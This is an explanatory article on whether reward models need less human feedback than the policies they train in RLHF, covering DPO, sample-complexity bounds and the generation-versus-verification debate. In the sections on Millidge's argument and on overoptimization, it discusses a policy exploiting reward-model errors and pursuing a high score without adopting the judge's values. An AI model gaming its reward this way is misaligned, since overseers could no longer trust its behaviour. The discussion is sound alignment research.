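# How much human feedback reward models need compared with the policies they train

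## What is learned and how the data are counted

Pretraining on a large corpus teaches a large language model to predict text and gives it grammar, facts and many skills. Developers then train it further on data from people so that it follows instructions and avoids doing harm. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates demonstrations, which are responses that someone wrote or chose as examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call this language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

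RLHF therefore uses most of its human labour to train the reward model, which is then used to train the policy. One common justification, called the generation-verification gap, is that a model that judges outputs well is simpler than one that produces good outputs, and so should need less data to learn. If so, a modest number of comparisons might do much to make a policy safe. This depends largely on what the model has to learn and how the data are counted.

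### One request, three learning targets

Suppose a user asks, "How can I read my partner's messages without her finding out?" A policy might give working instructions for putting spyware on her phone, or confident instructions that don't work. It might refuse in four words, or it might refuse, explain that secret monitoring is a serious intrusion, and offer to talk about the distrust behind the question.

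Recognizing a harmful response means judging a finished response to a prompt. A harm classifier does this by labelling the response harmful or not. Some cases are unclear, such as spyware instructions that don't work, and somebody has to decide how to treat them before labelling starts.

Producing a harmful response takes other knowledge: how phones store messages, which software can access them, and the order of the steps. Pretraining has probably supplied much of this already. Safety tuning tries to stop the policy from using this knowledge and does not need to teach it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem as selecting desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities.

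Producing an acceptable response is different again, because the policy needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on this point, allowing a question to have an enormous number of correct answers. Suppose ten refusals of the spyware request are equally good. A policy could spread its probability evenly over any non-empty subset of the ten, which makes 1,023 different policies, and a judge that accepts all ten refusals would give each policy a perfect score.

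A policy that replied "I can't help with that" to every request would produce no harmful instructions, but it would be useless and would have learned nothing about harm. Producing acceptable responses is hard because the policy must refuse the spyware question while still helping a user who wants to back up her own messages, which requires telling the two requests apart.

### From a comparison to a trained policy

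Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. The usual assumption about how people choose is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses. If the explained refusal has a reward of 2, the four-word refusal 1 and the spyware instructions −1, people would choose the explained refusal over the instructions about 95% of the time and over the short refusal about 73% of the time. If two responses had equal rewards, people would choose each half the time.

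Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to a set of comparisons, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

For each comparison, the loss function converts the score gap into a predicted probability of the choice the person made. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. A gap of 3 in favor of the person's choice gives a loss of about 0.05, while the same gap against it gives about 3.05. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences of scores.

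The loss depends only on differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a short proof that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This matters for safety because, if people compare two sets of spyware instructions and prefer the clearer one, the reward model learns which is better but not that both are unacceptable. Unlike a harm classifier, which learns from absolute labels and has a threshold, a reward model fitted only to comparisons has no threshold until somebody adds one.

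With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

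If one could optimize this objective perfectly, the result would have a simple form, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. For the spyware request, with invented starting probabilities:

| Response | Reward | Start | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
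|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | 2 | 20% | 65.9% | 87.5% |
| Four-word refusal | 1 | 20% | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Spyware instructions | −1 | 60% | 9.8% | 0.7% |

The harmful response becomes rare without ever reaching zero, because the multiplying factor is always positive.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs this formula backwards. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's probability of the same response. If the policy is the optimal one, solving the formula for the reward gives $\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. So one can put the policy's own log-probabilities where the reward used to be and fit the policy straight to the comparisons:

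$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred response over the rejected one by more than the reference policy did. The quantity $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ is the implicit reward model. In the β = 1 column of the table, the log-ratio for the explained refusal minus the log-ratio for the spyware instructions is 3, which matches the reward gap we started with. DPO and reward-model fitting also use the same kind of data, so they are the cleanest pair for testing whether a reward model or a policy learns faster from a given set of comparisons.

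### What counts as one example

Outside that pair, the data are harder to count. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, used three datasets, each counted in a different unit. Contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked model outputs for the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used prompts with no human labels, and the policy sampled responses to them for the reward model to score. A developer can generate as many of these responses as the computing budget allows. They can be counted as training examples, but they add no human judgement. Swamy and colleagues argue from information theory that sampling from the policy cannot create information that the preference data lacked.

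Even "one comparison" can mean different things. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, so they switched to treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without reweighting, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they generate more pairs. A ranking also holds less information than its number of pairs suggests. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking holds at most about 18.5 bits, while 36 unrelated yes-or-no answers could hold 36 bits. In *Fine-Tuning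 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a label is a choice of the best of four responses, which holds at most 2 bits.

Labels are noisy too. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labelers judged independently, each would side with the majority view about 84% of the time. The 2019 paper reports that its authors agreed with each other on about 60% of their four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%.

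Which pairs people see matters as well as how many. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of refusal or format but little about subtler faults, while pairs whose responses are too similar produce noisy and expensive labels. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives a more formal account, in which the number of comparisons needed depends on the margin (the reward gap within a pair) and on connectivity (roughly, how well the pairs link the responses to one another).

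Comparisons can't be converted into demonstrations at a fixed rate either. A demonstration may run to hundreds of words, but it shows what to do without ranking all the alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards that are linear in known features, comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. The result covers what each type of feedback can determine in total, not how much a single comparison or demonstration contributes. Part of the advantage comes from ranking behaviours with different starting points, whereas people who label language-model outputs normally compare responses to the same prompt.

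The policies and reward models in these counts all build on pretraining. Swamy and colleagues describe it as standard practice to give the two models the same architecture, and often the same initial checkpoint. To make the reward model, developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs a score. The two models can still differ in size. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites InstructGPT, which had a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion. Their starting points can also differ. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that starts from a pretrained model and a policy that starts from an instruction-tuned one. InstructGPT's reward model started from the SFT model, which had already been trained on human demonstrations,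 so a count of the reward model's comparisons leaves out those demonstrations and nearly all of the text behind it.

### Three meanings of "easier"

People who call judging easier than producing may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean less computation. A reward model can score a finished answer to the spyware question in one pass of the network, while the policy has to run once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

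They may mean fewer examples to learn from, but needing fewer examples and needing less computation don't always go together. For example, a door lock does almost no computation when it compares a typed code with a stored one, but someone who watches a thousand wrong codes fail learns almost nothing about the right one.

Or they may mean less human effort per label, which has the most direct support. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, states that people find it easier to compare outputs than to write demonstrations, and Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgements are often easier to collect. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. People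 gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. But training may still need a great many labels, even if each takes little effort. Comparisons can also be demanding, since choosing between two long answers about drug interactions may take a pharmacist.

### Sample complexity

Sample complexity, the standard formal measure of how much data a learner needs, is the number of training examples that suffices to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) defines it for policies as the smallest number for which some learning rule succeeds, at that number and every larger one, for any distribution of prompts and whichever reward in a known class is the true one.

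The simplest useful bound covers a finite set $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and labels without noise. The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training examples. It is then enough to have

$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

In Zhao's proof, a candidate with true error above $\varepsilon$ gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and gets all $n$ right with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $|H|$ such candidates, so the chance that any of them gets all $n$ right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

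For an error of 1% ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the formula gives about 1,690 examples for learning a judge from $2^{20}$ candidates (about a million) and about 14,160 for learning a policy from $2^{200}$ candidates. The policy class is $2^{180}$ times larger but needs only about eight times as much data, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the class size. Both class sizes are assumptions, so the example shows what would follow if judges were simpler than policies but is not evidence that they are.

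Learning from noisy labels takes more examples. Zhao's bound for this case gives the number of examples sufficient to guarantee that every candidate's measured error lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. This number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. With the same settings, it is about 87,800 for the judge and 711,600 for the policy.

Large neural networks do not follow such bounds closely. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the logarithm of the class size as a parameter count, with at most 32 bits for each 32-bit parameter. Under the noise-free formula, a reward model of 6 billion parameters would then need some 13 trillion examples, but InstructGPT's developers trained theirs on rankings for tens of thousands of prompts. Zhao explains that worst-case counting fails here because deep networks can fit completely random labels and still generalize well on natural data. How well they generalize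 therefore depends on which solution training finds, which can't be inferred from the size of the class.

The formula also treats each response as either right or wrong, so it fits a policy that imitates demonstrations only when each prompt has one right response. Where many responses are acceptable, Joshi and colleagues prove that a small class of candidate rewards can be enough for learning a policy from demonstrations. If the demonstrator always answers correctly, their method needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, while ordinary maximum-likelihood imitation can fail in the same setting. A simple reward can therefore reduce the data a policy needs, even when the policy is trained without comparisons. The error $\varepsilon$ also differs between the two models. For a reward model, it might be the share of response pairs put in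 the wrong order, while for a policy it is the shortfall in average reward against the demonstrator. A reward model that orders 99% of pairs correctly does not guarantee a policy within 1% of the best, since training may push the policy toward responses that the reward model misranks.

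## The argument that judging is easier than producing

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, describes a way to run RLHF online, which means collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest responses after each round of training. Paying people for all those labels would have cost too much for an open-source project, so the researchers trained a model on varied open-source preference datasets and used it to choose between the new responses. Other groups had already improved policies this way, and Dong and colleagues conjectured in passing that it worked because "the reward model (discriminator) usually generalizes better than the policy (generator)".

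Their evidence was indirect. One group had used a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters to guide a policy that reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with those of a strong reference model. In other experiments they cite, policies trained on a judge's verdicts outperformed policies trained directly on the fixed dataset the judge had learned from, with no additional human judgements. The judge may have generalized better, but these policies also trained on fresh responses, which could explain the gain by itself.

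*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports a result consistent with this argument. Updating the policy directly from new comparisons, without a reward model, improved somewhat on offline RLHF but performed much worse than a method that kept the reward model. The choices came from a simulator, not people. The researchers also tested only some variants, so a better method without a reward model may exist.

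### From a good judge to a safe policy

In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge based a much broader argument on the remark by Dong and colleagues. Many arguments that AI will end in catastrophe assume that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that in new situations an AI system stays competent but its aims no longer match what people wanted. Millidge thought the reverse more likely, because alignment depends on judging outcomes and capabilities depend on bringing them about, and he expected judging to be easier.

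For this to make safety tuning robust, four things have to be true:

1. The judge is cheap to learn.
2. The judge is right about the outputs that the policy comes to produce.
3. The policy takes on what the judge knows.
4. The result lasts.

Millidge's reasons mostly support the claim that judges can be trained with few resources. He accepts that a reward model may have weaknesses that a policy could find, especially if the policy optimizes against it without restraint and is much more powerful than the reward model. He adds that current systems typically have this gap in power.

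Even without a gap in power, a judge that needs little human feedback can still fail on the responses that matter, because training changes what the policy writes. Dong and colleagues point to an Anthropic run from 2022 in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the probability that the starting policy gave them. Over a response of 200 tokens, this is only about 13% per token, but the policy now regularly writes things that the starting policy would almost never have written. Dong and colleagues doubt that any dataset collected beforehand can cover them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one. Both findings are reasons to collect new labels as the policy changes, which increases the amount of feedback the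 judge needs.

### Millidge's reasons

Millidge first points out that reward models are often small, sometimes no more than a linear layer on top of a general model, and that developers rarely put serious effort into training them. This is true, but the layer can be small because the pretrained network beneath it supplies most of the ability, and the policy starts from a pretrained network too. Adding a layer also doesn't guarantee a good judge. Dong and colleagues tested reward models on a benchmark of response pairs, where guessing would get 50%. One built on LLaMA-2 13B picked the better response in 55.0% of the safety pairs. Another, built on the newer LLaMA-3 8B with a broader mix of preference data, got 87.8%. The base model and the data both changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. The second model got 99.4% of ordinary chat pairs right but only 65.1% of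 the difficult ones.

He adds that language models already judge ethical situations about as well as people do, because people discuss their values constantly and the training text includes much of that discussion. If so, a reward model needs few comparisons to learn what people value. But the policy learned from the same text, so this gives the reward model no advantage over it.

Another of his reasons is that an uncertain judge can assume a response is bad, whereas an agent pursuing a goal in an uncertain world has to explore and take risks. This works only if the judge can detect its own uncertainty. A reward model returns a single score, which doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. Developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but models trained on the same comparisons may share the same mistakes. A judge that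 marks down every unfamiliar answer will also teach the policy to refuse harmless requests. Nor is caution unique to judges, since a policy can refuse when it is uncertain.

Millidge also appeals to human experience, writing that almost all human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and very few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. But the first of his two main causes, not knowing what we want, sounds rather like a failure of judgement.

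In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the view that checking solutions is generally easy, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the 2017 Atari experiments. Wentworth thinks that if he researched any one of the things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, fridge or flip-flops, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these problems, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. If Christiano is right, people can hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results, but if Wentworth is right, the work will have faults that nobody knows to look for.

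One commenter replied that enough study would turn up faults in any product, and that the important question is whether buyers choose well in the time they have. When the commenter looked into popular products, they mostly found clever features they had missed. Another commenter found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether answers are usually easy to check.

Millidge's last piece of evidence is that children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, long before they can do much about it. But toddlers are judging whether things suit them. A reward model for safety has to judge whether a response would harm someone else, which small children are generally not good at.

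### P and NP

Millidge's remaining reason comes from mathematics, where checking a proof is often far easier than finding one. The complexity classes P and NP make this precise. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them quick to check but slow to solve.

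*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives Sudoku as an everyday example. A puzzle with 30 clues has 51 empty squares, and there are $9^{51}$ ways to fill them, or about 5 followed by 48 zeros. Good solvers avoid trying them all, but nobody knows a method that stays fast as the grid gets larger. Checking a finished grid only requires looking at its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes.

This gap is one of computation. The solver and the checker both start with the complete rules, and neither learns from examples. Someone with a perfect checker and unlimited time could find a solution by trying every grid until one passed. So anyone with enough data to judge perfectly also has enough data to produce, given enough time. This shortcut is unsafe with a real reward model, because a learned judge is imperfect and an exhaustive search would find responses that it wrongly approves of. But the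 belief that P and NP differ gives no reason to expect that a reward model needs fewer comparisons than a policy.

The appeal to NP has another weakness. Checking is easy for problems in NP because the class is defined by having solutions that are easy to check. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* includes several problems whose answers aren't easy to check: which fridge would best suit a person's long-term values, whether a contractor's code has security holes, and whether one of a hundred people who each built part of a product did their part properly if the product failed at launch.

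A commenter objected that choosing a fridge isn't a hard computational problem, because nobody has defined it as a computational problem. Likewise, no formula determines whether an answer about reading someone's messages is harmful, so people have to supply the standard through their labels. Complexity theory wasn't designed to establish how many labels that takes, because that is a question about data.

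### Programs that halt

Wentworth also has a counterexample from computer science, in which producing something is trivial but checking it is impossible in general. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. One that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program halts.

The usual reply is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. If I ask for a program that halts and can't work out whether the one I get does, I can send it back and ask for a simpler one. A program with no loops and no calls to itself obviously halts, so plenty of acceptable programs are easy to check. I can also ask the programmer for a proof, which can make a slow check quick. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but checking that a number is the product of exactly two primes can be very slow, because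 it may mean finding them. If the person who made 10,403 also tells me that it is 101 × 103, I only have to multiply those numbers and check that each is prime.

Sending doubtful cases back works as long as the flawed ones look doubtful. Someone who wanted to fool the checker would write a program that looked certain to halt but had a subtle flaw. The checker then has to catch every trick an opponent might think of, since missing one is enough for it to be fooled. This is why writing secure software can be easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure.

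Defenders of easy checking reply that although finding a security hole may be hard, others can usually confirm it once somebody points it out, if necessary by attacking the system. A second AI system could therefore search for flaws, and people could check its reports. This helps a good deal, but confirming one flaw does not show that no others remain, and a safe system needs something closer to that guarantee. Wentworth's side adds that we would rarely notice a flaw that was truly hard to recognize, so the shortage of known examples proves little. The defenders respond that people can still test how hard flaws are to spot by planting some and timing how long others take to find them.

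A reward model faces a version of this problem even if the policy has no intentions. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those the reward model scores too highly by mistake, and this is how overoptimization begins. The reward model also normally has to score a response without clarification, and training continues using that score.

### Producing without identifying

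Wentworth's example is also about computation, but learning theory has a counterpart about learning from examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a learner. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings or numbers. The adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its members one by one, in any order that eventually includes every member. After each one, the learner must name the language in the identification game, while in the generation game it must produce a member that the adversary hasn't shown yet. Nobody tells the learner whether its answers are right, and it wins if they are all right from some point on.

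Suppose the candidates are evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers. Some have a first number and increase forever, while others extend forever in both directions. The adversary shows the learner 7 and then 12. Any candidate that contains both has steps of 5 or 1, so it must also contain 17, 22, 27 and so on. From then on, the learner can produce new members without making a mistake.

If the adversary plays well, the learner can't name the sequence, however much computing power it has. The adversary counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps going until the learner guesses "every whole number from 0 up". Then it shows −1 and carries on counting upwards until the learner guesses "every whole number from −1 up", and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary counts forever, and that guess would have been the right answer. If the learner makes the expected guess every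 time, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, positive and negative, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

A learner can generate correct answers even when it can never be certain of any of them. Suppose the adversary adds any finite number of stray numbers to an increasing, evenly spaced sequence. Every number the learner has seen might be a stray, so no new number is guaranteed to belong to the sequence. But the learner can take the two largest numbers so far and add the gap between them to the larger one. After 3, 8, 20, 30 and 35, it would answer 40. This always works once the adversary has shown all the strays and two members of the sequence larger than any of them, although the learner never finds out that it has reached that point.

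Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm wins the generation game for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, the algorithm considers a longer stretch of the list and keeps a candidate only if it fits all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Each kept candidate therefore lies inside those kept from earlier in the list. After enough examples, the true language is always among the kept candidates, so the smallest one is either the true language or lies inside it. The algorithm takes its answer from that smallest candidate, which makes the answer right even though the algorithm doesn't identify the true language.

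The difference can also show up in the number of examples needed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a case in which the language is either all strings or all strings of even length. A learner that has to produce new members needs no examples, because strings of even length belong to both languages. A learner that has to name the language could see a million strings of even length and still not know whether "cat" belongs.

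Judging takes more data than producing here, but the adversary shows the learner only strings that belong. A single label marking "cat" as unacceptable would settle whether it belongs. Harm classifiers learn from such labels, while comparisons only rank responses against each other.

### Generation against prediction

In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) compare generation with prediction, in which the learner sees examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable and must then label new ones. They find that either task can be possible when the other isn't.

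In one of their examples, zero and all the negative numbers are always acceptable, and so is an unknown selection of the positive numbers. A generator can answer −1, −2, −3 and so on forever without error. Labels for a thousand positive numbers don't help a judge classify the next one, since the selection can be anything.

In another, the positive numbers come in blocks of growing length: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. The acceptable numbers are one of these blocks together with either all the even negative numbers or all the odd ones. An adversary can choose a block of a million numbers and show the generator all of them, and those examples still won't determine whether −1 or −2 is acceptable. Whatever number of examples we fix in advance, the adversary can choose a block at least that large. A judge can make at most two mistakes by calling every positive number unacceptable until a correction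 reveals the block, and treating the even negative numbers as the acceptable ones until corrected.

Li and colleagues measure the difficulty of generation by the closure dimension, the largest number of distinct examples that can still leave only finitely many items common to all the candidates that fit them. If this number is $d$, a generator that has seen $d+1$ distinct examples can generate correctly from then on. The closure dimension has no fixed relation to the standard measures of how hard a class is to predict, so we can't infer from the ease of judging whether generation is possible from a fixed number of examples, or the other way round.

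In these theorems, the judge sees unacceptable examples and may make some mistakes, while the generator sees only acceptable examples and must eventually make none. Because of these differences, the theorems don't show whether a reward model or a policy would learn faster from the same comparisons. They do rule out any general law that judging needs less data than producing.

Producing a response can also be easier than judging one. If someone asks for help spying on a partner, the policy can keep to a small set of safe responses, or even give the same explained refusal every time. A judge has to score whatever it receives, including working instructions, broken instructions, instructions hidden in a short story, or a refusal that happens to name an app that would work. In practice, the judge only has to score what policies actually write, so its job is also easier when the policy's responses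 stay familiar. It loses this advantage when training moves the policy toward unfamiliar responses.

Keeping to a safe subset works only if the subset is known to be safe. Li and colleagues add one more candidate to their example with the safe negative numbers, in which only the positive numbers are acceptable, so −1 might now be wrong. A generator can still succeed eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough, even if that number can differ from one candidate to another. In prediction, by contrast, adding a single candidate never makes a learnable class unlearnable. Refusals are like the negative numbers, in that they are a safe answer to the spyware request but could do real harm to someone who asks what to do about an overdose.

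### How much breadth costs

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm stays correct by generating from smaller and smaller parts of the language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the language the algorithm still covers by its density, which is roughly the fraction of the language's first $n$ members that the algorithm ever produces, as $n$ grows. A generator for the positive whole numbers that only produced 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would never be wrong, but it would cover six of the first million numbers, and its density would be zero. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) notes that the original algorithm can also have zero density.

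Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a generator that sees random examples instead of ones chosen by an adversary, and must eventually be able to produce every unseen member of the language and nothing outside it. They prove that for most collections of candidate languages, this is impossible for a large class of generators, including models that predict the next token. Generation therefore loses much of its advantage over identification when this breadth is required. If the generator also sees strings labelled as outside the language, breadth becomes possible for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining may matter so much because it contains negative examples.

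A weaker requirement is easier to meet. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every countable collection of languages, some algorithm reaches a density of at least one half, the best general guarantee possible. But this density is an average over the whole language. For some collections, any generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions barely covered.

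A safe policy needs to handle a wide range of prompts to help with medicine, law, phone backups and everything else, but it doesn't need a wide range of answers to each one. By analogy, a policy could perform well on average and still be useless for a whole category of requests, such as questions about drug doses. Finding where it can safely help with those requests would take examples of what to avoid as well as what to say.

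### Whether alignment or capabilities generalize further

Millidge opposes the view that capabilities generalize further than alignment. That view rests largely on an argument about feedback from the world. If an AI system has a false belief about how something works, its plans tend to fail, and the failures help to correct the belief. Nothing similar corrects a slightly wrong aim. A system that pursues an imperfect stand-in for what people want may behave well as long as the two agree. When it becomes capable enough to reach situations where they disagree, it will skillfully pursue the stand-in instead of what people want.

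Millidge replies that values are fairly simple and that a language model learns them from its training text with almost no extra training. Writing in 2024, he thought acting coherently over long periods in a complicated world was much harder, and he pointed to the trouble AI agents had with it. Agents have become far more capable since then, so this part of his case has weakened.

Millidge's evidence suggests that AI systems will understand what people value. Someone who expects capabilities to outpace alignment can accept this and still doubt that a system will act on its understanding. A policy might predict a judge's verdict perfectly and use the prediction only to get a high score. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the policy will adopt the values the judge has learned and keep them as its abilities grow.

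Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) includes a rough measurement of how much a policy learns from its reward model. During training, the researchers used held-out comparisons to check how often the policy gave the response people preferred a higher average log-probability per token than the other response. The policy favoured the preferred response less often than the reward model did. The researchers suggested that their training might have room for improvement. But a policy doesn't need to correctly rank two responses that it would never write, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the reward model's knowledge was missing from the policy's behaviour.

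## How published training runs divided their human data

Developers who train a policy on human feedback have to decide how much to collect as demonstrations and how much as comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons in their Atari and robot experiments, while InstructGPT's developers paid for both. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Dou, Liu and colleagues built a reward model called POLAR and used it to improve several existing chatbots (*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, 2025).

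| Project | Demonstrations | Human judgements for the reward model | Material for training the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | None | 700 comparisons per task | The agent's own attempts |
| Atari, 2017 | None | 5,500 comparisons per game | The agent's own play |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | About 117,000 summaries by Reddit users | 64,832 comparisons | The policy's own summaries |
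| InstructGPT, 2022 | Responses written by contractors | Rankings for tens of thousands of prompts | The policy's responses to unlabelled prompts |
| POLAR, 2025 | None added to the existing chatbots | 150,000 rankings of three responses | The policy's responses to 1.25 million prompts, with reference answers written by other models |

The material in the right-hand column needs no new labels, so human labels tend to make up a small share of what a policy learns from. This share is weak evidence of how many labels the reward model needs.

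### Labels as a share of experience

In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 choices per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, which came from a formula. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent outperformed a standard agent trained on the game's own score, because people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars.

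The researchers also taught an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or roughly one comparison for every 3,000 frames. They estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Labeling would therefore account for more than half of the combined cost, even though people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

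Only a small share of the experience was labelled, partly because the researchers asked for labels less often as training went on. After twice as many steps, they asked half as often, so each doubling of the training time added about the same number of labels. A longer run would have had a smaller labelled share, regardless of how hard the judging was to learn. But when they collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

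Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation for the small share in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*. In each phase of their algorithm, people compare $M$ pairs of trajectories (complete runs of behaviour), and the algorithm fits a reward model to their choices. It then updates the policy $T$ times without changing the reward model. Each update has $B$ steps, and each step needs two new trajectories, which nobody has to compare.

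Over $N$ phases, people make $NM$ comparisons while the updates use $2NTB$ trajectories. Du and colleagues take $M$ and $B$ to be about equal, because increasing either one reduces its corresponding error at the same rate. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio of comparisons to trajectories is then $1/T$.

They tested the algorithm in a small artificial environment, using 30 phases, setting both $M$ and $B$ to 2,500 and trying three values of $T$. These settings imply the following totals, including some extra trajectories for exploration:

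| Policy updates per phase ($T$) | Comparisons | Trajectories | Comparisons per 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75,000 | 7.7 million | 9.7 |
| 100 | 75,000 | 15.2 million | 4.9 |
| 200 | 75,000 | 30.2 million | 2.5 |

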